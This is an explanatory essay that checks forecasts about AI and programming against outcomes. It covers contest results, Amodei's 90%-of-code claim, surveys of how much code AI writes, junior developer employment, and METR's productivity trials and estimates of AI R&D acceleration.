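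In a February 2022 blog post, *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the system to a talking dog and was astonished that anyone would complain about the dog's grammar. He was confident that programming would look different from then on, though he saw no obvious route from winning contests to conquering humanity. One of his readers, Alexander Kruel, gave more specific reasons to expect progress. He noted that AlphaCode had 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while language models with 280 billion already existed. He also recalled that DeepMind's AlphaGo had needed months of training to beat the best Go players, whereas its successor, AlphaGo Zero, took days. Kruel gave no date, so his comment gets no score, but he was right about the direction and the kind of improvement to expect.

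On 18 June 2021, about three weeks before OpenAI published its Codex results, a question opened on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Users forecast when an AI will get more than 80% of contest problems right at the first attempt. In March 2025, after 139 people had forecast, the median was 2027 and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2025 to 2029. By October 2025, only two more people had joined, the median was 26 May 2027, and the upper end of the middle half had moved out to February 2030.

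In the meantime, AI systems had done very well at a much harder event, the September 2025 ICPC World Finals, which is the last round of the main international contest for university teams. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, collected the companies' accounts. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 answered 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the hardest one and chose which solutions to submit. OpenAI said its first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the best human team solved 11 in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 within the same five hours, a gold-medal result. Willison initially couldn't establish whether the models had been able to run their code, but an OpenAI researcher later confirmed that OpenAI's had, without internet access.

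The system solved 11 of the 12 problems on its first submission, or 92%. With so few problems, that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 62%. But finals problems are far harder than the ordinary contest problems in the question, so a system that does this well on them would very probably solve more than 80% of the ordinary ones. The system wrote several candidates privately before submitting one, but human contestants also draft and test privately, and judges count only what they submit. The crowd's median of 2027 was therefore too skeptical, and its October forecast was already out of date when people read it.

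Metaculus forecasters also underestimated progress on APPS, a large collection of programming problems. A 2022 question was about the best score on the easiest tier when only the first answer counts. The result for 2022 was 7.08%. For 2023, the median forecast was 42.5% and the middle half of the distribution ran from 32.9% to 54.6%, according to a later copy of the Metaculus page. The actual score was 54.5%, nearly eight times the 2022 result, while the median forecast implied a sixfold increase. Fewer than ten people had made forecasts for 2023.

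The crowd did better when it had to judge a short period. Metaculus user RyanBeck (2024) asked, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* The 489 forecasters put the chance at about 1%, and no AI won. But OpenAI announced o3, with a Codeforces rating of 2727, in the last two weeks before the deadline.

### Why contests fell so early

Mirzayanov had a good reason to be skeptical, since contest problems do require invention. But he and many others underestimated how much invention a machine can replace with a large number of attempts, provided that something reliably checks them.

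Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds once in ten thousand tries will produce about a hundred correct programs in a million tries. The remaining difficulty is finding one of them. Contest problems come with a few worked examples, and AlphaCode could run its programs on those and discard the ones that failed without human help.

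OpenAI had seen the same effect in Codex. It solved 28.8% of the short functions with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to be correct. If every function had been equally hard, Codex would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts. So repetition helped a great deal on functions within the model's reach but did little for the rest, and further progress required better models.

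Checkable answers also made that easier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, an automatic check grades the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Contest problems suit this method well because hidden tests can check a solution in seconds without anyone reading the code, and public archives hold thousands of such problems. OpenAI trained o1 and its successors partly in this way, and o3's Codeforces rating was more than 800 points above o1's. Kruel's comparison with Go was apt because the rules of Go also determine who won. Larger models and more computing power contributed too, and the published results don't separate their effect from that of training against tests.

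Inventing an algorithm under time pressure is easier for a model trained against tests than interpreting an unclear email from a customer, because the email comes with no tests. For people the algorithm is harder, and those who found contest problems difficult tended to assume that AI would too.

### What the skeptics had right

The most sweeping early claim came from the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who argued in "The End of Programming" (*Communications of the ACM*, January 2023) that writing programs was heading for extinction. He predicted that trained systems would replace most human-written software, and that AI would write whatever simple programs were still necessary. Welsh gave no date or measure, so his claim cannot be scored. AI has become very good at writing conventional programs, but software in 2026 still consists largely of code rather than trained models.

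In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for AI to automate fully. The most common category, with 91 answers, was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes mathematicians and AI researchers as well as programmers. The same panel expected AI to build a whole payment site by 2028. The two answers are consistent only if these jobs involve much more than writing programs to a specification.

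That distinction has held up. Codex's developers warned in 2021 that the model struggled when a description contained a long chain of operations. Later models have largely overcome this, but many real requests leave out something the customer forgot to mention, and a good programmer notices the gap and asks. Benchmarks seldom measure this skill because their makers treat an incomplete description as a defect, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Removing incomplete descriptions is fair to the models, but it also removes one of the hard parts of the job from the benchmark.

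The gap was wide for GPT-5, which answered 11 of 12 World Finals problems correctly in September 2025 but had a 50% time horizon of only about two and a quarter hours on METR's software tasks. METR marks most of those tasks automatically, so vague requirements can't explain the whole difference. The tasks also require a model to navigate unfamiliar files and recover from its own mistakes, which contest problems rarely do.

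The objection about large codebases has weakened more. In late 2023 the best model fixed almost none of the issues in SWE-bench, which come from real projects. A year later o3 fixed most of the issues in the cleaner subset. But people who know a project well still have an advantage. An AI that opens a project for the first time is in much the same position as the outside contractors who worked much more slowly than METR's own maintainers. The objection is strongest for jobs that require unwritten knowledge and have unclear goals.

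| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 (published 2022) | Researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues | Even chance that AI can write Python code | 2029 | Reached between 2021 and 2024 | Too skeptical |
| Summer 2022 | Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Even chance of simple Python functions | About 2027 (2025 by Alexander's count) | Reached between 2021 and 2024 | Too skeptical |
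| October 2023 | Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Even chance of simple Python functions | About 2025 | Reached between 2021 and 2024 | Too skeptical |
| October 2023 | Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | At least an even chance of a payment site built from scratch | 2028 | Feasible by late 2026 | Too skeptical |
| March 2025 (question opened June 2021) | Metaculus crowd | Even chance that AI solves over 80% of contest problems at the first try | 2027 | 11 of 12 World Finals problems at the first submission, September 2025 | Too skeptical |
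| Question opened August 2022 | Metaculus crowd | 42.5% on APPS introductory problems | 2023 | 54.5% | Too skeptical |
| 2024 | Metaculus crowd, on RyanBeck's question | About a 1% chance that an AI wins a Codeforces contest | End of 2024 | None won | Right |
| February 2022 | Alexander Kruel, commenting on Aaronson's post | Larger models and better training could improve on AlphaCode quickly | None | Ratings rose fast from 2024 | Cannot be scored |
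| February 2022 | Aaronson | Programming will look different | None | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored |
| January 2023 | Matt Welsh | Trained systems will replace most software, and AI will write the rest | None | AI writes programs well; code remains | Cannot be scored |

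## Did AI come to write most code when executives said it would?

The most quoted prediction about AI and programming was about the share of code that AI writes, which is much harder to measure than success on contest problems.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, was asked about AI's effect on jobs in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. He said the world was not far from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought "we'll be there in three to six months", and added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

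The deadline for the 90% was therefore 10 September 2025. The twelve-month part cannot be scored because Amodei hedged it with "may". He also expected programmers to keep deciding what a program is for, making its overall design, fitting it to other people's code, and judging whether it is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still did those tasks, and eventually to take over the tasks.

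He never specified whether he meant lines of code or the work behind them, or whose code he meant. He could have meant all code written by programmers anywhere, or the code at Anthropic, whose experience he was drawing on. With the one-tenth tolerance, a share of 81% would have been enough on any of these readings.

### All code

Estimates of how much code AI writes rely on samples, because nobody counts all the world's code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI was writing 30.1% of US developers' functions in the programming language Python by December 2024, three months before Amodei's prediction. To produce the estimate, researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on 80 million contributions to GitHub.

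The figures nearest to Amodei's deadline come from DX, a company that measures the work of software teams. Each quarter it asks developers what share of the code they merged into their project's shared version was written by AI, not counting code that people substantially rewrote. In the last quarter of 2025 the average across 266 companies was 22%, about a quarter of what he had forecast.

At the twelve-month mark, in early 2026, the share was still only 27.4% across more than 500 organisations, according to a summary on daily.dev. DX's explanation was that models had improved a great deal in late 2025 but teams had not yet changed how they worked. The next quarter's figure supports this. DX's *AI in engineering* reports that AI wrote more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026, nearly double the previous share.

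These numbers are rough because, as DX explains, they are developers' own estimates. In late 2025, people who used AI daily put its share of their merged code at 24%, and people who used it monthly put it at just over 20%. Someone who uses a tool once a month seems unlikely to get a fifth of their code from it. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* warns that developers may overlook code from fully autonomous agents, or exaggerate if they think their managers want to see them using AI.

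The results also depend on what counts as AI-written code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, asked 1,149 professionals how much of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted". The average answer was 42%, almost twice DX's figure for the end of that year. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains that found 47%. All of these figures are well below 81%.

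But averaging developers' percentages doesn't give AI's share of all code. Suppose one developer merges 1,000 lines, all written by hand, and another merges 10,000 lines, of which AI wrote 95%. Their average AI share is 47.5%, but AI wrote 9,500 of their 11,000 lines, or 86%. If the heaviest users of AI also produce the most code, as seems likely, the surveys understate AI's share of the total.

John Gruber saved Amodei's 90% claim for a year, expecting to laugh at it on 13 March 2026. Instead, he concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of the lines of code generated that day, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would have written before. He guessed that AI might be generating ten times as much code as people were writing, which would make its share about 91%.

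GitHub figures suggest the same. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, developers made about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) on the site in 2025. By mid-2026 the pace was 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. If people still made a billion commits a year by hand, those would be about 7% of the total. This is only a hint, because a commit can contain one line or thousands, and AI already had a part in many of the 2025 commits. On the most generous count, which includes every hobby project and throwaway app, the 90% claim may have come true by mid-2026, most of a year late.

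### Code at Anthropic

Amodei has mostly defended the claim as one about his own company and its customers. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and complained that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Journalists reported that answer, but Amodei qualified it when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, saying this was true on many teams but not uniformly.

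Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed the claim that October in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He drew on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but that the company-wide average was about 50%.

Greenblatt thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as a script that somebody runs once and deletes. But he also thought that most people who hear "90% of the code" have merged code in mind. His count was fairly favorable to Amodei in other ways. He included code that people would never have bothered to write without AI, provided that it was the sort of thing they do write, and he tested the claim only at Anthropic. He wrote that the prediction looked substantially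 worse for professional software as a whole.

Greenblatt then scored Amodei's forecast. A range of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half, and so perhaps a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. That didn't happen, so the forecast would get a Brier penalty of 0.42. Greenblatt instead measured the loss in bits and estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival did, so Greenblatt would have put the chance of a miss at somewhat more than 70%, compared with Amodei's 35%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of his post because he hadn't published a forecast beforehand.

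Outsiders can't check the private conversations, but the 50% fits the figures that Anthropic released later. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic dated the start of the rise to February 2025, when it launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude's share of the code that the company merged was in the low single digits before then and above 80% by May 2026. October 2025 falls about halfway between those dates. The original forecast was bold by comparison, because on 10 March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and only a few weeks earlier its share at his own company had been close to zero.

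Three different numbers came out of Anthropic in January 2026:

- Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the company's statement that Claude generated more than 90% of the software powering its own new versions.
- Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gave 70–90% across teams, for code written "with Claude Code assistance", a looser standard.
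- Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the figure at "pretty much 100%" for the whole company. He hadn't written any code by hand for more than two months. In Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, a spokesperson gives 70–90% instead.

Anthropic explained part of the discrepancy a few months later. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covered only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. Greenblatt had drawn essentially the same distinction in October. The 80% is probably an undercount, because the company's tracing has gaps and other software, not people, generated some of the lines it couldn't trace.

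The claim finally came true in September 2026, when Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic, according to the company's filing to sell shares on the stock market (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The filing doesn't define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so the figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the share passed 81% between May and September on any sensible count of merged code. That took 14 to 18 months instead of the three to six Amodei had allowed, or 0.33 to 0.43 times the pace implied by the six-month limit. Greenblatt had estimated 9 to 15 months, ending in June 2026. The May figure puts that estimate within the tolerance, or close enough that the known undercount covers the difference.

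### Lines and useful work

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the 90% had "happened, at least at some places", and called it "a very weak criterion" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Patel had brought up compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for the machine. Compilers have produced nearly all such instructions for decades, and people don't credit them with doing the programming.

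Amodei agreed, and listed a series of increasingly strong claims. The first two are that AI writes 90% and then 100% of the lines of code. The next two are that it does 90% and then 100% of today's software engineering tasks from start to finish, including testing features, setting up computers and writing memos. The last is that demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

AI can write a large share of code even if people write almost as much as before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had still typed as much as they did in 2024 and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would have been 87.5%. Many engineers there say they stopped typing code, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they did.

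Code volume also grows faster than the value of the work. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In the following quarter, according to Montoro, the average code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, output rose more than fivefold in about three months, and it is not believable that useful work rose that much. Because AI makes it easy to generate code of little value, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code.

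Anthropic has also tried to measure the work more directly. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude took some part in over 90% of the company's research and development but led the work in only 26% of tasks. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) gives the February share as zero. Anthropic's own models did the rating. So in late summer 2026, Claude wrote about nine tenths of the code and led about a quarter of the work. The 26% covers research and development as a whole, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, not just programming.

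If "90% of the code" meant 90% of a programmer's work, the prediction was false in September 2025, in March 2026 and still in late 2026. That reading is unfair to Amodei, because in the same answer he left the design work to people. But he made the stronger claim in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he predicted that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027.

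### Other companies and one skeptic

Google has published the clearest series of figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at more than 25% in late 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code. The share has risen more slowly than at Anthropic, and Google is a far larger company with much more old code.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories, and in some of its projects, was probably "written by software". ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* quotes the remark and judged at the six-month mark that Amodei's prediction was nowhere near coming true. Nadella's phrase is broader than "written by AI", because ordinary programs have long generated routine code. His remark and Pichai's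 figures describe the present, so they are not judged here as predictions.

An earlier figure is less reliable. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, then the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, said that AI was already generating 41% of code, and people kept quoting him for years. Dubach traces the number to GitHub's count of how much code its Copilot users accepted from the tool. That count covered only people who had chosen to use AI, but Mostaque applied it to everyone.

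The most prominent executive to contradict Amodei was Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quotes him a day after Amodei spoke as saying the number would be "more like 20-30%", not 90%. For a year he was almost exactly right, as DX's shares of 22% and 27.4% show. But he disputed the result as well as the timing, arguing that for every simple use of automated programming there is a complicated one where it makes no sense. That would hold only if the models stopped improving, and within about 15 months AI's share of merged code had passed half. His claim gets a rating of "partly right".

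In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that this would be the year of an AI agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities "of around a good mid-level engineer". By the end of the year AI was better than most engineers at contest problems but unreliable on software jobs that take days, which mid-level engineers routinely finish. The claim could be defended as right or wrong, so it cannot be scored. In the conversation with Nadella he also guessed that AI would do perhaps half of Meta's development within the next year, but there is no agreed measure of "development".

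### Programmers' jobs

Some executives went further and predicted the end of the occupation. Mostaque said in 2023 that there would be no programmers in five years, or by 2028. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Dubai in February 2024 that his industry's task was to make computers that nobody needs to program, because ordinary language would be enough. He gave no date. In mid-2024 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told employees it was possible that most developers would not be coding in 24 months, or after "some amount of time". His prediction cannot be scored because he called it only possible and left the date open. His rough timing looks reasonable in hindsight, since 24 months later AI was writing more than half of merged code in DX's sample.

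Garman was talking about how developers spend their day, and Mostaque about whether the job would exist. The press often conflated these two claims, as it did with Amodei's. The first has come true for many people. Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. The second has not come true even at Anthropic, since the filing still describes engineers. In *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026), Cherny suggested in February that the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of the year, but his employer was still using it eight months later.

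The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment in software development would grow by 17% between 2023 and 2033, or about 1.6% a year. Some of the evidence since then looks worse, mainly for beginners. Nolan reported in January 2026 that openings for entry-level software engineers had declined as AI's share of code rose, but that nobody had established a causal link.

Using payroll records, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that the number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. They saw similar gaps between young and older workers in other occupations highly exposed to AI. The gaps remained when they compared workers within the same company, so a general downturn at technology firms would not explain them.

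The timing makes it hard to attribute the fall in young developers' employment to AI alone. Their employment peaked around the time ChatGPT came out, and a year later the best model still fixed almost none of the issues in SWE-bench. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising quickly when they stopped. Comparing workers within a company removes the effect of cuts that hit everybody equally, but employers who over-hired may stop recruiting beginners first. The evidence supports a fall in junior jobs, to which AI has probably contributed by an unknown amount, but not a collapse of the occupation.

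The table lists the 90% claim in a separate row for each way of counting code. By the September 2025 deadline, the claim was too bullish for merged code, both across companies and at Anthropic.

| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code, counting what companies merge | September 2025 | 22% in late 2025; more than half by mid-2026 | Too bullish |
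| March 2025 | Amodei | The same, counting merged code at Anthropic | September 2025 | About 50% in October 2025; over 90% of contributions in September 2026 | Too bullish |
| March 2025 | Amodei | The same, counting all useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | September 2025 | Probably nearer 90% than 50%, depending on what counts | Cannot be scored |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | 27.4% of merged code across companies; 70–90% at Anthropic | Cannot be scored |
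| March 2025 | Krishna | The share will be 20–30%, not 90% | None; Amodei's dates for the timing | 22–27% for a year, then more than half | Partly right |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | 90% at Anthropic takes 9 to 15 months from Amodei's claim | June 2026 | More than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, an undercount | Right |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg | An AI agent as able as a good mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Ahead on contest problems, behind on long tasks | Cannot be scored |
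| April 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI does perhaps half of Meta's development | April 2026 | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored |
| Mid-2024 | Garman | "Possible" that most developers are not coding | About mid-2026 | AI writes more than half of merged code; many developers still code | Cannot be scored |
| February 2024 | Huang | Nobody will need to program | None | Companies still employ programmers | Cannot be scored |
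| 2023 | Mostaque | No programmers in five years | 2028 | Companies still employ programmers | Not yet due |
| 2024 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Software development jobs grow 17% from 2023 | 2033 | Fewer junior jobs so far | Not yet due |

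## Did AI tools speed programmers up as much as forecast?

A programmer whose AI writes most of the code may finish no sooner, because prompting the model and checking its work also take time. In early 2025 METR measured the net effect on completion time in a randomised trial and asked experts to forecast the result. Forecasts rarely get such a clean test, since all the experts were predicting the same measured quantity and nobody could argue afterwards about what a forecast had meant.

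### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

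METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' own estimates to correct for difficulty. They fitted this equation:

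log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's earlier estimate of the time without AI, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and ε is chance variation. The effect of AI on time is e^β − 1. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Without F to correct for difficulty, the gap would have been 34%.

The interval almost reaches zero, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size.

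### How far off the forecasts were

The researchers collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine learning researchers. They gave these experts a detailed description of the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and offered $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. The developers' forecasts came from their time estimates for each task, and after the study they estimated how much AI had helped.

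| Group | Average estimate of AI's effect on time | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI | Miss, in percentage points | Miss from the nearest end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less | 37 minutes | 58 | 41 |
| Machine learning researchers | 38% less | 37 minutes | 57 | 40 |
| Developers, before | 24% less | 46 minutes | 43 | 26 |
| Developers, after | 20% less | 48 minutes | 39 | 22 |
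| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes | | |

The economists' average forecast implied that the work would take about half as long as it did. The machine learning forecasters did no better, and none of the 54 predicted a slowdown. At least one economist predicted a slowdown, but that forecast of 82% more time was also far off.

The two professions probably didn't arrive at nearly the same wrong number independently. The research available at the time may have misled both. Becker and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies, which reported gains of 21% to 65%. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, but models are trained on many examples of that task. Other studies counted commits or lines of code, which are unreliable measures of useful work. None of the six studied experienced developers working on their own projects with tasks fixed in advance.

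The developers' error is harder to explain, since they had just done the work and still thought AI had sped them up overall when it had slowed them down. Yet their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the time each one took (0.64 with AI allowed, 0.59 without). They also had some idea of where AI would help, because there was no slowdown on the third of tasks where they expected the biggest savings.

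### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' overoptimism about AI. They were free to ignore it when it didn't help, so a developer who judged it correctly should have lost little time. Another was how well they knew their projects, which left less for AI to add. Two more were the projects' size and their reliance on unwritten knowledge about why the code was the way it was, both of which made things harder for the models. The fifth was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The researchers treat this analysis as suggestive because the trial was too small to test each cause separately.

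Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a partial web browser written in JavaScript, described his part in the trial on his site, domenic.me. He did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, over about a month of weekends. One of the nine, a batch of tests he had expected to take an hour, took 4 hours 20 minutes. He found that the agents ignored the style of neighbouring files, got stuck on trivial errors and were surprisingly bad at turning web standards into code. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that isn't in the standard, even after he corrected it.

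Without AI, Denicola simply coded on a project he knew well, and the screen recording kept him from getting distracted. He thought AI had made repetitive work more engaging but not faster, which is one plausible reason why developers felt faster than they were. It also fits with 69% of the developers continuing to use Cursor after the trial.

Some people blamed the slowdown on inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. Denicola doubted this, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, but one person is too few to show whether inexperience caused the slowdown.

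Becker and colleagues said they were not claiming that their result applied to most programmers, to work on small new projects, or to better ways of using the same models. They also warned that later models might speed up the programmers they had studied, perhaps soon. In a preliminary test, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for tasks on some of the same projects, but they left out things like documentation and tests.

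### The follow-up that broke down

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the raw results:

- Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more.
- New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable. More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

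Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI makes no difference, the experiment will measure no time saved.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their reported times hard to interpret, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

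Some social media posts nevertheless presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) warned against them in April in *METR’s developer productivity research*. The figure applied to only ten people, and their group had the wider interval.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled both groups and found that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6%, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half looked like the most favourable cases in the rest, which gave a saving of about 20%. This rough calculation deliberately leans towards a large effect, and TFD doesn't offer it as a best guess.

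The follow-up suggests that the slowdown measured in 2025 did not last, so people who expected it to persist were too skeptical. Both new intervals extend only to a 9% slowdown, short of the original 19%, and the missing developers and tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. The gain could still be small, since the follow-up doesn't establish a large one.

In a piece updated in October 2026, Dubach makes the more careful skeptical argument that teams that write code faster needn't deliver software faster, because requirements, review and testing still hold them back. This argument doesn't depend on the 19% figure, and the follow-up experiment didn't test it. Dubach also acknowledges that METR's later estimates can't establish current gains.

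### What people report about themselves

As experiments became harder to run, METR turned to surveys. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about their use of AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2. Speed and value can differ because, for example, an interactive dashboard might take far longer to build by hand but add little to a research project.

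Looking back, respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to what the developers in the trial believed at about the same time, since a 20% saving in time means working 1.25 times as fast. But the trial measured their speed at 0.84 times. The survey covered different people, who may really have gained, but agreement between self-reports is weak evidence when the only one that researchers checked against measured times was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the same factor applied to the doubling that respondents reported for March 2026, the true gain would be about 1.3 times, though there is no particular reason to expect the bias to stay constant.

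The sample has other problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the value.

AI companies ask their staff similar questions. Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold gain in March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

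### Estimates from the work itself

Another way to measure the speedup is to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. METR (2026) had an AI model do this for 5,305 coding sessions from January 2026, in which seven METR staff used Anthropic's Claude Code. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time actually spent.

These figures are upper bounds, partly because people choose AI for the tasks it suits and spend part of the day on other things. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done. The figures also include work that people would not have done without AI, which made up about 47% of one staff member's sampled work, measured by estimated time. The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, which fits Denicola's 2025 expectation that running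 many agents in parallel was the best hope for efficiency.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. It counted the days on which a person's output would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. These rose from 1% of working days in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% by the second quarter of 2026. This too is an upper bound, and it comes from people who build an AI coding tool.

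In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person implied for its researchers. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

If code output grew 8-fold and researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, their total output would have grown about 2.8-fold. Kwa calculated that if AI used 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same job, researchers' output would have roughly doubled. His central guess was a 2.5-fold increase, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

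Research also needs computing power, which limits how much it speeds up when researchers become more productive. By one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, multiplying the output per researcher by 2.8 would make a company's research only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at that wider quantity, which *AI 2027* had also forecast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. That implies AI sped up progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times, close to Kwa's figure. The agreement is less significant than it looks, because the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the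 benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

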